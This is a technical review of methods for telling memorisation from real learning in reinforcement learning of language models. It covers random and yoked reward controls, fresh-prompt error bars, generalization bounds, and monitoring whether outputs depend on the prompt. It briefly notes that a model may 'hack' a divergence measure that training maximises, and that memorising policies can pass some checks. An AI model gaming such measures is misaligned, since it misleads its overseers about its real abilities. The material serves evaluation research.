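In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier normally and gave every training image an additional random label, one of 100,000. A single extra layer on the classifier's final features learned to predict about 70% of these labels when they stayed the same. When the researchers reshuffled the labels at every pass, accuracy stayed near chance, or one in 100,000. This result supports the precaution only indirectly, because the labels were outputs in supervised training, whereas a shuffled hint is an input in reinforcement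 learning.

Their method suggests another control, in which a team could add 50 prompts to the training set and choose the stored answers at random. Only memorisation can raise the expected reward on these prompts above 25%, but the control also trains the policy on some wrong answers. A policy that scores high on these prompts could still have learned other things. When Becker and colleagues suppressed memorisation, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but fell on the smaller CIFAR-100.

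### Changing the reward

Random rewards work as a control because they carry no information about correctness. Mao and colleagues prove this by comparing two runs that share every random draw, including the coin tosses that set the rewards, but have different answer keys. Neither run uses its key, so both sample the same answers, receive the same rewards and make the same updates. This holds only if the team does not use test scores to choose a run or decide when to stop.

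One control run with random rewards is not enough, because results vary widely between runs. At the OLMo-2 checkpoint where the average gain was largest, four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the others gained much less or nothing. If half of all runs show the effect, the chance of missing it is 50% with one run and about 6% with four.

Elicitation is still possible if random rewards bring no gain, because a reward that pushes steadily in one direction might bring out an existing ability that random rewards do not. A control that rewards format alone is therefore a useful addition. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, format rewards produced nearly half the gain from correct rewards.

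A consistent training signal can help even when it favours wrong answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one mathematics problem at a time, for 100 passes, using a reward that did not depend on a stored answer. They chose six training problems on which the highest-reward answers were mostly wrong, yet the model's answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. According to the paper, training strengthened the model's existing preferences, which happened to favour the right answer on those two problems. This is elicitation, though two test problems are too few to show how often it happens.

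Assigning rewards by coin toss also changes how often the model is rewarded. In the puzzle team's run, the success rate climbed from 20% to 80%, but under a fair coin it would stay near 50%. A yoked control removes this difference. It gives a second copy of the model the same rewards that the first copy earned, in the same order, regardless of the second copy's answers. GRPO then computes the same advantages for every group in both runs.

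Copied rewards do carry some information about prompt difficulty, because they tend to be higher on easy prompts. GRPO removes this information by subtracting each group's mean reward, but an algorithm that used one baseline for all prompts would not.

### How many fresh prompts?

The standard error of an accuracy score p on N independently drawn prompts, with one answer to each, is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

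For a score of 25% on 400 fresh prompts, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/400), or about 2.2 points. The 95% range is about 21% to 29%, which is easily narrow enough to tell the memoriser from the hint-follower but too wide to detect small improvements. If two policies score 25% and 28% on separate sets of 400 prompts, the difference has a standard error of about 3.1 points.

Sampling more answers to each prompt gives a more precise score if the policy guesses on every prompt. But if it always solves a quarter of the prompts and always fails on the rest, eight answers per prompt provide no more information than one.

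Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, separate these two sources of error. They prove a bound that can limit memorisation without any fresh prompts. With m training prompts, n answers to each, and an update to the model that compresses to C bits, accuracy on new prompts is at least

training accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

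where δ is the probability that the bound fails. Take 1,000 prompts, many answers to each, and a δ of 5%. If the training accuracy is 100% and the update takes up only 100 bits, accuracy on new prompts is at least 80%. With 2,000 bits, just enough to store the answers to 1,000 four-option questions, the guarantee drops to 16%. The memoriser's 25% is consistent with that.

Ordinary updates are far too large for a useful guarantee, so Zhu and colleagues trained a normal model with RLVR and transferred what it had learned to a copy with very few trainable parameters. Their bounds on the compressed models' accuracy came within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured values on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guarantee does not cover the original model.

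Testing on fresh prompts is simpler, if the team has them, because the size of the update no longer matters. With 400 fresh prompts, a standard bound of the same kind gives 95% confidence that the policy's true accuracy is at most about 6 percentage points below its score.

The prompts have to be fresh. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to check this when a model's training data is secret. During RLVR, a model's answers to the prompts it trains on become more alike, while its answers to other prompts stay varied. The method samples several answers to a prompt and counts the edits needed to turn an answer into the ones most similar to it. Low counts suggest that the prompt was in the training set, although an easy prompt might also produce similar answers. The method tests for exposure during RLVR, so it does not replace tests for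 contamination in earlier training.

Ye and colleagues left out Qwen3 because its smaller models had already acquired reasoning abilities from larger models trained with reinforcement learning, which would have made it harder to tell what RLVR itself added.

A team with enough computing power can also vary the number of training prompts, since more prompts take longer to memorise. A memoriser's accuracy on fresh prompts should stay at 25% however many prompts it trained on. If that accuracy rises after training on very few prompts, this suggests elicitation, as in the experiment with single problems.

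### The reward at first encounter

Every training prompt is new to the policy until the policy trains on it, so the reward on its first attempt works like a test score. A team can often get this reward from existing logs. If GRPO samples eight answers to a prompt before updating the policy, all eight count as first attempts.

Statisticians call this approach prequential, or test-then-train, evaluation. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* traces it to work by A. P. Dawid, beginning in 1984. The learner predicts each outcome exactly once and never uses later outcomes to predict earlier ones.

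A useful control is to compare reward on prompts the policy is seeing for the first time with reward on repeated prompts from the same stage of training. If the policy is only memorising, reward climbs on repeated prompts but stays flat on new ones. If it is learning a rule, reward rises on both. The policy samples its answers the same way in both cases, so sampling differences cannot explain a gap between the two rewards, as they might when comparing training reward with a separate test.

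With a small training set, the first pass ends too soon to show whether the policy is memorising or learning. The puzzle team uses 128 of its 1,000 puzzles per step, so the policy sees its last new puzzle at step 8 of a run that lasts several hundred steps. The team could start with 600 puzzles and add 50 more every 50 steps, up to step 400. If the policy only memorises, it should score about 20% on each new set of 50, even when it scores 80% on the old puzzles. A score of 20% on 50 puzzles has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so one new set would be enough to detect that 60-point gap.

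*Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) points out that averaging scores over all first encounters is pessimistic because it includes scores from early in training. Averaging over a recent window avoids this. First-encounter scores also lose their value if a new prompt closely paraphrases an old one, and they cannot distinguish learning from elicitation.

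### One experiment repeated 1,200 times

Masking a signal can show that a successful policy ignores it. Nyaupane and Bhupatiraju (2026), in *When Does Feedback Help?*, tested small neural networks that design voltage-clamp experiments on simulated cells. In a voltage-clamp experiment, a researcher sets the voltage across a cell's membrane and records the resulting current. A policy chose a short or long voltage pulse, received the current it produced, and then chose a second pulse. Its reward was higher if the recordings helped predict the cell's response to another pulse.

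Two long pulses earned the highest reward on the training cell, 1.30 nats, compared with 0.75 to 1.14 for the other sequences. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) The researchers tested five trained policies in 240 new conditions each, with different cells, equipment and noise. The policies chose two long pulses in all 1,200 runs, and masking the current changed none of these choices.

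The policies still looked good beside some more sophisticated methods:

| How the pulses were chosen | Prediction gain, nats per sample |
|---|---|
| Planner that assumes ideal equipment | 0.0370 |
| At random | 0.0401 |
| Always two long pulses | 0.0407 |
| Trained policy | 0.0407 |
| Trained policy, current masked | 0.0407 |
| Planners that know the real equipment | 0.0451 to 0.0458 |

The row for two long pulses shows that feedback contributed nothing to the trained policy's advantage over the planner that assumes ideal equipment. A team that compared the policy only with that planner might credit the advantage to feedback. Part of the advantage may come from longer recordings, since two long pulses took 28 milliseconds and the planner's choices averaged about nine.

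The training setup makes this result less surprising. The policies trained on noise-free recordings from one cell, so the same first pulse should have produced the same current every time, which made the feedback effectively a fixed signal. They also trained for only 40 episodes after a warm-up, and Nyaupane and Bhupatiraju stress that better-trained networks might use feedback.

A masking test that finds no effect is more convincing if the same test can detect feedback use where it exists. The researchers therefore built a second task in which the best second pulse depended on the first current. In three earlier pilot versions, the task was too easy or knowing the right category did not help. In the final version, the policies chose one pulse on all 100 draws from one group of simulated cells and a different pulse on all 100 from the other. The remaining uncertainty about the cell was 0.199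 nats, compared with 0.284 for the best fixed choice. With the current masked, the policies made that fixed choice every time and the uncertainty rose to 0.284.

The policies used feedback but remained simple. A rule with one threshold, at a current of 537.7 picoamperes, reproduced all their choices on 200 new draws. On a separate prediction task, feedback improved the result by less than five millionths of a nat per sample, so a policy can use a signal and still gain very little from it on the outcome that matters.

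### True, random and flipped rewards in a prompt

Some language-model agents improve through in-context reinforcement learning, in which they read their earlier attempts and the rewards those attempts earned, without changing their weights. Because the reward is part of the input, researchers can change it to test whether the model uses the reward or some other signal.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, first let models keep their earlier attempts in memory as they worked on programming problems and simulated science tasks. The models scored higher than when they made repeated attempts without memory. The gain was almost as large when the researchers flipped the rewards, so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best, and about as large when they randomised or removed the rewards.

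In that experiment, a change in the rewards could also change which attempts the model went on to make and store. The researchers therefore ran a second test with a fixed memory. For each programming problem, they sampled five attempts and showed the same five in every condition, changing only the rewards. Six models worked on 30 problems from each of two benchmarks, which made 360 pairs of model and problem:

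| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement over working without memory | 213 | 59.2% |
| Improved, but true rewards did not beat both random and flipped ones | 133 | 36.9% |
| Improved, and true rewards beat both | 14 | 3.9% |

If the three kinds of reward were interchangeable and scores never tied, true rewards would come first in about a third of the 147 improved pairs, or 49. The actual count was 14, which suggests that ties were common, and the researchers put ties in the middle row. The table shows that true rewards seldom gave a clear advantage, but it does not measure how much the models used them.

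A separate analysis of Qwen-3.5-9B measured how often the model reproduced stored attempts, with and without seeing their rewards. Without memory, 16.3% of its programs matched one of ten stored attempts. Showing it those attempts without rewards raised the figure to 34.3%. The model reproduced the worst attempt in 0.7% of cases without memory, 3.1% when it saw the attempts alone, and 2.5% when it also saw their true rewards. Showing the low reward therefore reduced the rate, but by less than showing the attempt had raised it. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list had a much larger effect, raising the rate at which the model reproduced it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

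The model was copying from its prompt, which is different from storing answers in its weights. The experiment is still a good template for the puzzle team because it holds the earlier attempts constant and changes only the message about them. Kwon and colleagues did not test models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context, or models with more than 100 billion parameters.

### Twins with the same rewards

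In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) used yoked rewards to test whether a model learns a new task faster if its earlier rewards depended on its answers. The design comes from experiments in which two animals received the same electric shocks but only one could stop them.

Two copies of Qwen3-0.6B played a game in which each chose A or B twice. For the first copy, "B, then A" earned a reward 90% of the time and any other sequence 10% of the time. The second copy received the first copy's rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Each copy lost 0.2 reward whenever it chose B first. The starting model had already learned to answer "B, then A".

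Across eight pairs, the copies whose rewards depended on their answers gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games. The other copies gave it in 634 games and chose A twice in 2,369, which avoided the cost. The rewards before costs were identical by design, so plotting those rewards could not have shown a difference between the copies.

Both copies then learned a new version of the game with different symbols. The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers gained an average of 4.0 points more than their yoked twins (95% interval 2.8 to 5.2) and did better in all eight pairs. In further runs, Schulz added reference copies that had no reward training. The yoked copies learned about as fast as the reference copies, so rewards they could not control had done little harm. The copies that could control their rewards gained 3.8 points more than the reference copies.

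Most of that benefit may have come from practice. Copies trained to imitate the controlling copies' answers, without receiving their rewards, gained 3.4 points over the reference copies. Yoking equalises the rewards, but the copies soon give different answers and so practise different things.

Schulz removed this difference in a second experiment by writing the answers in advance. Both copies trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards consistently followed "B, then A". That copy gained 8.7 points more on a new three-step task (interval 7.7 to 9.5) and did better in all 16 pairs. It is unclear whether it benefited from the link between answers and rewards itself or from updates that always pushed in the same direction.

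These experiments measure the speed of later learning, not memorisation. In the first game the prompt never changed, so a policy that always gave one answer could earn the maximum reward, and the game could not distinguish a memorised answer from a general rule. The models were also small and the tasks artificial. A team using yoked rewards as a control would need to check what the second copy practised before attributing a difference to the information in the rewards.

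### An order for the tests

Tests on existing logs and finished policies cost far less than new training runs, so they should come first:

| Order | Test | Extra work | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare reward on first and repeat encounters | None, if the logs identify each prompt | Elicitation, contamination, or memorisation after a short first pass |
| 2 | Test on fresh prompts | One evaluation | Elicitation or undetected contamination |
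| 3 | Use a constant signal, then a shuffled one | Two evaluations | That the signal was needed only in training, or that a blank hurt by being unfamiliar |
| 4 | Retrain with a constant signal | At least one training run | That the original policy relied on the signal, or that the gain was elicitation |
| 5 | Retrain with random or copied rewards | Several runs | Elicitation, if there is no gain; some learning from reward, if there is |
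| 6 | Vary the number of training prompts | Several runs at each size | Elicitation, or a mixture of memorisation and learning |

How many of the listed tests a team needs depends on the results. If the puzzle team's policy scores 80% on its training puzzles and 20% on 400 fresh ones, memorisation explains the rise and the team can stop after the second test. If it scores 80% on both, memorisation cannot explain the rise, and the team needs the later tests to find out what does. Retraining without the feedback message would show whether the message's wording helped. Only changing the reward could show whether the marks taught the policy to solve the puzzles or brought out an ability it already had.

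## Measuring from logs whether outputs depend on the input

Training logs usually contain the policy's outputs as well as their rewards. A team can use the outputs to measure whether the policy's reasoning depends on the prompt. Entropy, the usual measure of output variety, cannot show this.

### Why entropy misses the problem

A policy that chooses between two equally likely texts has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that chooses among eight equally likely texts has 3 bits. Developers watch entropy during training because a sharp fall can mean that the policy has settled on a few outputs. However, they usually measure it within each prompt, where it can stay high even if the policy ignores the prompt and only varies its wording.

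Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this "template collapse". To detect it, they start from a standard identity:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the prompt and Z is the reasoning text. H(Z) is the total variety of texts across all prompts, and H(Z | X) is the average variety of texts for a single prompt. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much about the prompt can be inferred from the text.

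Suppose there are four equally common puzzles, and each policy chooses evenly among the texts available to it:

| Texts the policy uses | Total variety | Variety within a prompt | Dependence on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different texts for each puzzle | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| The same two texts for every puzzle | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The same eight texts for every puzzle | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
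| One different text for each puzzle | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

A policy with a separate pair of texts for each puzzle has the same within-prompt entropy as a policy that uses one pair for every puzzle. A policy that draws on the same eight texts for every puzzle has the highest entropy of the three, so a team that monitors only entropy might think it the healthiest.

### Matching each text to its prompt

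Nobody can list every reasoning text that a language model might write, so Wang and colleagues estimate the dependence from a batch of training samples:

1. Take a batch of P prompts, with several sampled texts for each.
2. Calculate how probable the policy finds each text under every prompt in the batch, including the one that produced it.
3. Find the prompt that makes the text most probable.
4. Count how often this is the text's own prompt.

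The result is called retrieval accuracy. If the texts don't depend on the prompts, it falls to the chance level of 1/P for P prompts, or 1.56% for 64 prompts and 12.5% for the eight prompts per batch in the main experiments. A text that begins "If Anna is honest, Ben must be lying" is much more probable under a puzzle about Anna and Ben than under one about Carla and David, but "Let me check each statement carefully" is about equally probable under both.

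The method needs no second model or new samples, but it requires scoring each text against the other prompts as well as its own. With eight prompts and 16 texts for each, that adds 896 text-prompt pairs to the 128 that match a text with its own prompt.

A second version measures how much better the text fits its own prompt than the batch as a whole:

(log-probability under its own prompt − log of its average probability over all P prompts) / number of tokens

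Suppose a ten-token text has a log-probability of −20 under its own prompt and −40 under each of seven others. The average of the eight probabilities comes almost entirely from the text's own prompt, and its logarithm is about −22.08. The text's log-probability under its own prompt is therefore 2.08 higher than the log of the average, or about 0.21 per token. Before dividing by length, this difference cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the number of prompts, P, which is 2.08 for eight prompts. Once every text clearly identifies its prompt, the measure cannot show any further increase in dependence.

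### How well the measure tracks performance

Wang and colleagues tested language-model agents on seven tasks: Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid; two kinds of mathematics problem; question answering with a search tool; shopping on a simulated website; and programming. Most experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B. Without a countermeasure, retrieval accuracy fell before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Checking the output format did not reveal the problem either, because some runs produced almost perfectly formatted outputs even though their reasoning depended little on the input.

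The researchers then compared runs with different training settings. A normalised form of the second version, applied across all turns of a task, had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success. The correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. A correlation of +0.39 is useful but moderate, and individual runs on Sokoban show how far the two can diverge. Each run in the following table used a different rule to choose which prompts to train on:

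| Prompts kept for training | Peak success | Retrieval accuracy at the peak | Entropy at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% | 2.76 |
| Highest reward variance, up to 90% of the total | 38% | 84% | 1.64 |
| Reward variance at least a fifth of the highest | 45% | 36% | 3.01 |
| Chosen by length of response | 16% | 91% | 1.65 |

The most successful run in the table had the lowest retrieval accuracy and the least successful had the highest, so retrieval accuracy is not a reliable way to rank finished policies. A fall in retrieval accuracy during a run is still a reason to look more closely.

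### Why reasoning might stop depending on the prompt

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to prompts on which all the sampled answers earn nearly the same reward. The advantages on such a prompt are close to zero, so the reward has little influence on the update. They prove that the size of the reward gradient on a prompt is at most

√(variance of the reward on that prompt) × √(average squared length of the gradient of log π)

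With rewards of 0 or 1, the first factor is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.1 at 99%. Training objectives often also include regularisation terms, such as a penalty for drifting from a reference model or an entropy bonus. These terms don't depend on the reward, so they dominate the update when the reward gradient is small. Wang and colleagues argue that they then gradually reduce the differences between the policy's responses to different prompts.

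Their measurements support the first part of this account. When they sorted prompts by reward variance, the reward gradient grew with the variance, while the regularisation gradient stayed about the same. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) likewise found that the drift penalty dominated updates on mathematics problems where every sampled answer earned the same reward.

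To test how reward variance affects the policy, Wang and colleagues trained four models on Sokoban, each on a different quarter of the prompts ranked by reward variance. From the highest quarter to the lowest, success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and the measure of dependence on the input fell from 0.95 to 0.73. But prompts with low reward variance are also likely to be unusually easy or hard, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variance from that of difficulty.

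It is less clear that regularisation causes the loss of dependence. The drift penalty compares the policy with the reference model on the same prompt, and the reference model's responses normally depend on the prompt, so the penalty should help to preserve that dependence. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that a policy close enough to the reference model has similar mutual information. In one of their comparisons, runs that used the drift penalty or the entropy bonus as a countermeasure kept their dependence on the input stable, while the run without filtering lost it.

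The bound also applies less directly to GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards cancels the shrinkage unless those rewards are all equal. Wang and colleagues argue that when the variance is low, this division amplifies noise.

### Dropping prompts with nearly equal rewards

One remedy is to rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance, keep the top ones until their variances add up to a chosen share of the batch total, usually 90%, and train only on those. Suppose eight prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The first two add up to 9 of the total 10, so the filter keeps only those two. In one Sokoban experiment, it kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of eight.

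These are the peak success rates for Qwen2.5-3B with two training algorithms:

| Task | PPO, all prompts | PPO, filtered | GRPO, all prompts | GRPO, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9% | 28.9% | 12.1% | 21.1% |
| FrozenLake | 67.0% | 77.9% | 70.9% | 67.9% |
| MetaMathQA | 92.6% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 92.4% |
| Countdown | 97.9% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 97.9% |

The filter helped most on Sokoban. With PPO, it always helped on this task, but the size of the gain is uncertain because filtered scores ranged from 23.6% to 38% across the paper's comparisons. The filter also shortened each training step on Sokoban by 26% to 41%, because fewer samples entered the gradient calculation.

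On FrozenLake, GRPO did worse with the filter. Wang and colleagues found that reward variance differed little between prompts in this setting, so the filter discarded data without separating informative prompts from uninformative ones. The filter's advantage also disappeared when they made movement in FrozenLake mostly random, because reward variance then reflected luck more than the quality of the agent's choices.

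Other work gives mixed support for filtering. In a smaller-scale setting in *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), ordinary GRPO outperformed a version that replaced prompts with no reward variance. A different experiment in *RAGEN-2* kept every prompt but trained only on the eight best and eight worst attempts at each. Success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while measured dependence on the input fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Better performance therefore does not require greater dependence on the input, at least by this measure.

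This kind of filter would probably not prevent memorisation. Once a policy has memorised a puzzle, all its answers are right, so the variance is zero and the filter drops the puzzle. Training then concentrates on puzzles the policy has not yet memorised, which could even speed up memorisation.

### Why a memoriser passes

The measure detects policies that ignore the prompt, but a memoriser has to recognise each puzzle to produce its stored answer. If it also writes distinctive text for each puzzle, its retrieval accuracy will be close to 100%, as it would be for a policy that solves the puzzles.

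Even when outputs are short, the mutual information between prompt and output can't distinguish solving from memorising on the training prompts. Suppose a policy writes only a letter from A to D, and each letter is correct equally often. A perfect solver and a perfect memoriser give identical answers to these prompts, so both have 2 bits of mutual information.

Fresh prompts don't make the measure more useful for this purpose either. A memoriser might repeat the names in a new puzzle and then guess the answer, so its text would still identify the puzzle.

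### Exchanging only the auxiliary signal

A small change would make the method test the auxiliary signal instead of the prompt. This adaptation is an inference from the method, not a published result. The team keeps each text with its own prompt and exchanges only the signal. For a text Z written in response to prompt x and signal c, it compares

log π(Z | x, c) with log π(Z | x, c′)

for the other signals c′ in the batch, and counts how often the text's own signal gives the highest probability. With feedback messages, the policy's first attempt must also stay the same. If several prompts have the same hint, the team should compare distinct hints, so with four possible hints chance is 25%.

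If four hints are equally common and a policy gives the hinted answer 97% of the time and each of the other three answers 1% of the time, the mutual information between the hint and the answer, with the prompt held fixed, is about 1.76 bits. It is zero for a memoriser that ignores the hint. The adapted measure therefore distinguishes these two policies, although both pass the original measure.

If the signal is fixed, every comparison gives an exact tie. The puzzle team would see this as soon as it tried to swap its feedback messages, and would discover the fault in the service. It could substitute new messages, but their unfamiliar wording would cause the same problem that a blank signal causes in tests of a finished policy.

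A policy can also quote a signal without using it. If it writes "The hint is C" but always answers B, only its text depends on the hint. Scoring only the final answer avoids counting the quotation as use of the hint. A random number that stays attached to each puzzle is harder to handle, because a policy that uses the number to look up a memorised answer will pass even the adapted test.

Researchers already use closely related measures for images. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how much each token depends on the image, using the same kind of Kullback–Leibler divergence as Gao and colleagues. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) compares the policy's output with and without the image, using a similar measure derived from the mutual information between image and output given the text so far. Neither paper tests which image in a batch best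 fits a text.

High sensitivity doesn't prove that a policy uses an image well. *PRPO* (2026) notes that a large divergence may come from a brittle reaction to small numerical changes. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which introduced PAPO, warns that a model may "hack" the divergence if training maximises it, since it has no upper limit. Checking whether answers change correctly is a stricter test. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports that long training on real images can push accuracy on counterfactual image pairs below the original model's, even while benchmark gains persist.

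### Accuracy before memorisation

Another measure uses a model's history on each training prompt to estimate how well it will do on new ones. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, developed it for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce stored solutions. They noticed that models often finished training with nearly perfect accuracy on the training problems but differed widely on test problems. A model solved some training problems in its own words before it began to copy the stored solutions, while on others it gave wrong answers until it began to copy.

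After each pass through the data, the researchers sampled solutions to every training problem and recorded its accuracy, the share of samples with the right final answer. They also calculated the perplexity of the stored solution, which is low when the model assigns that exact text a high probability. If the perplexity was at or below a threshold, they counted the problem as memorised and scored it zero for that pass. Otherwise, its score was its accuracy. The pre-memorisation accuracy is the highest score so far, or the current accuracy if that is lower.

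In this invented example, the threshold is 1.2:

| Pass | Problem 1: accuracy | Problem 1: perplexity | Problem 2: accuracy | Problem 2: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.9 | 0% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.5 | 10% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.05 | 100% | 1.05 |

The model ends with 100% accuracy on both problems, but its pre-memorisation accuracy is 60% on the first and 10% on the second. The average, 35%, would be the estimate of its accuracy on new problems.

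Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using GSM8K and MATH. They varied the learning rate, the amount of training data and the number of passes over it. The measure accounted for 94% of the variation in Llama's test accuracy on GSM8K and 95% on MATH. For Gemma, it accounted for 97% on GSM8K and 88% on MATH. The estimates were also close to the actual test scores.

Pre-memorisation accuracy also helped to identify which training problems a model had learned only by rote. When the model had to begin its solution with "First" or "We know that" instead of the memorised text, its accuracy fell much further on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy than on the others.

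The method still needs some test problems, because Kang and colleagues chose the threshold that best predicted test accuracy. One to three training runs were enough to set the threshold for further runs with the same model and dataset, provided those runs differed in test accuracy and included some memorisation.

The measure would need a new definition of memorisation to work for reward training. In RLVR, the policy usually has only a final answer that the checker accepts, not a stored solution to copy. A policy could memorise that answer and write a different justification each time, so variety in the reasoning would not show that it had solved the problem.

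One possible replacement is the probability that the policy gives the right answer before it writes any working. A high probability may mean the policy has stored the answer, and the team could set the prompt's score to zero from then on. This inference is also untested. The rule would wrongly exclude easy problems that the policy can solve without working, and four-option questions would need a threshold well above the 25% expected from guessing.

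The reward on a first encounter needs no threshold, but it gives only one early reading for each prompt and doesn't measure what the policy learns later. An adapted version of pre-memorisation accuracy could track the same prompts throughout training. A team would still need fresh prompts to set the threshold for this measure, so it would save effort mainly when the team plans many similar runs or wants to know which prompts the policy has memorised.
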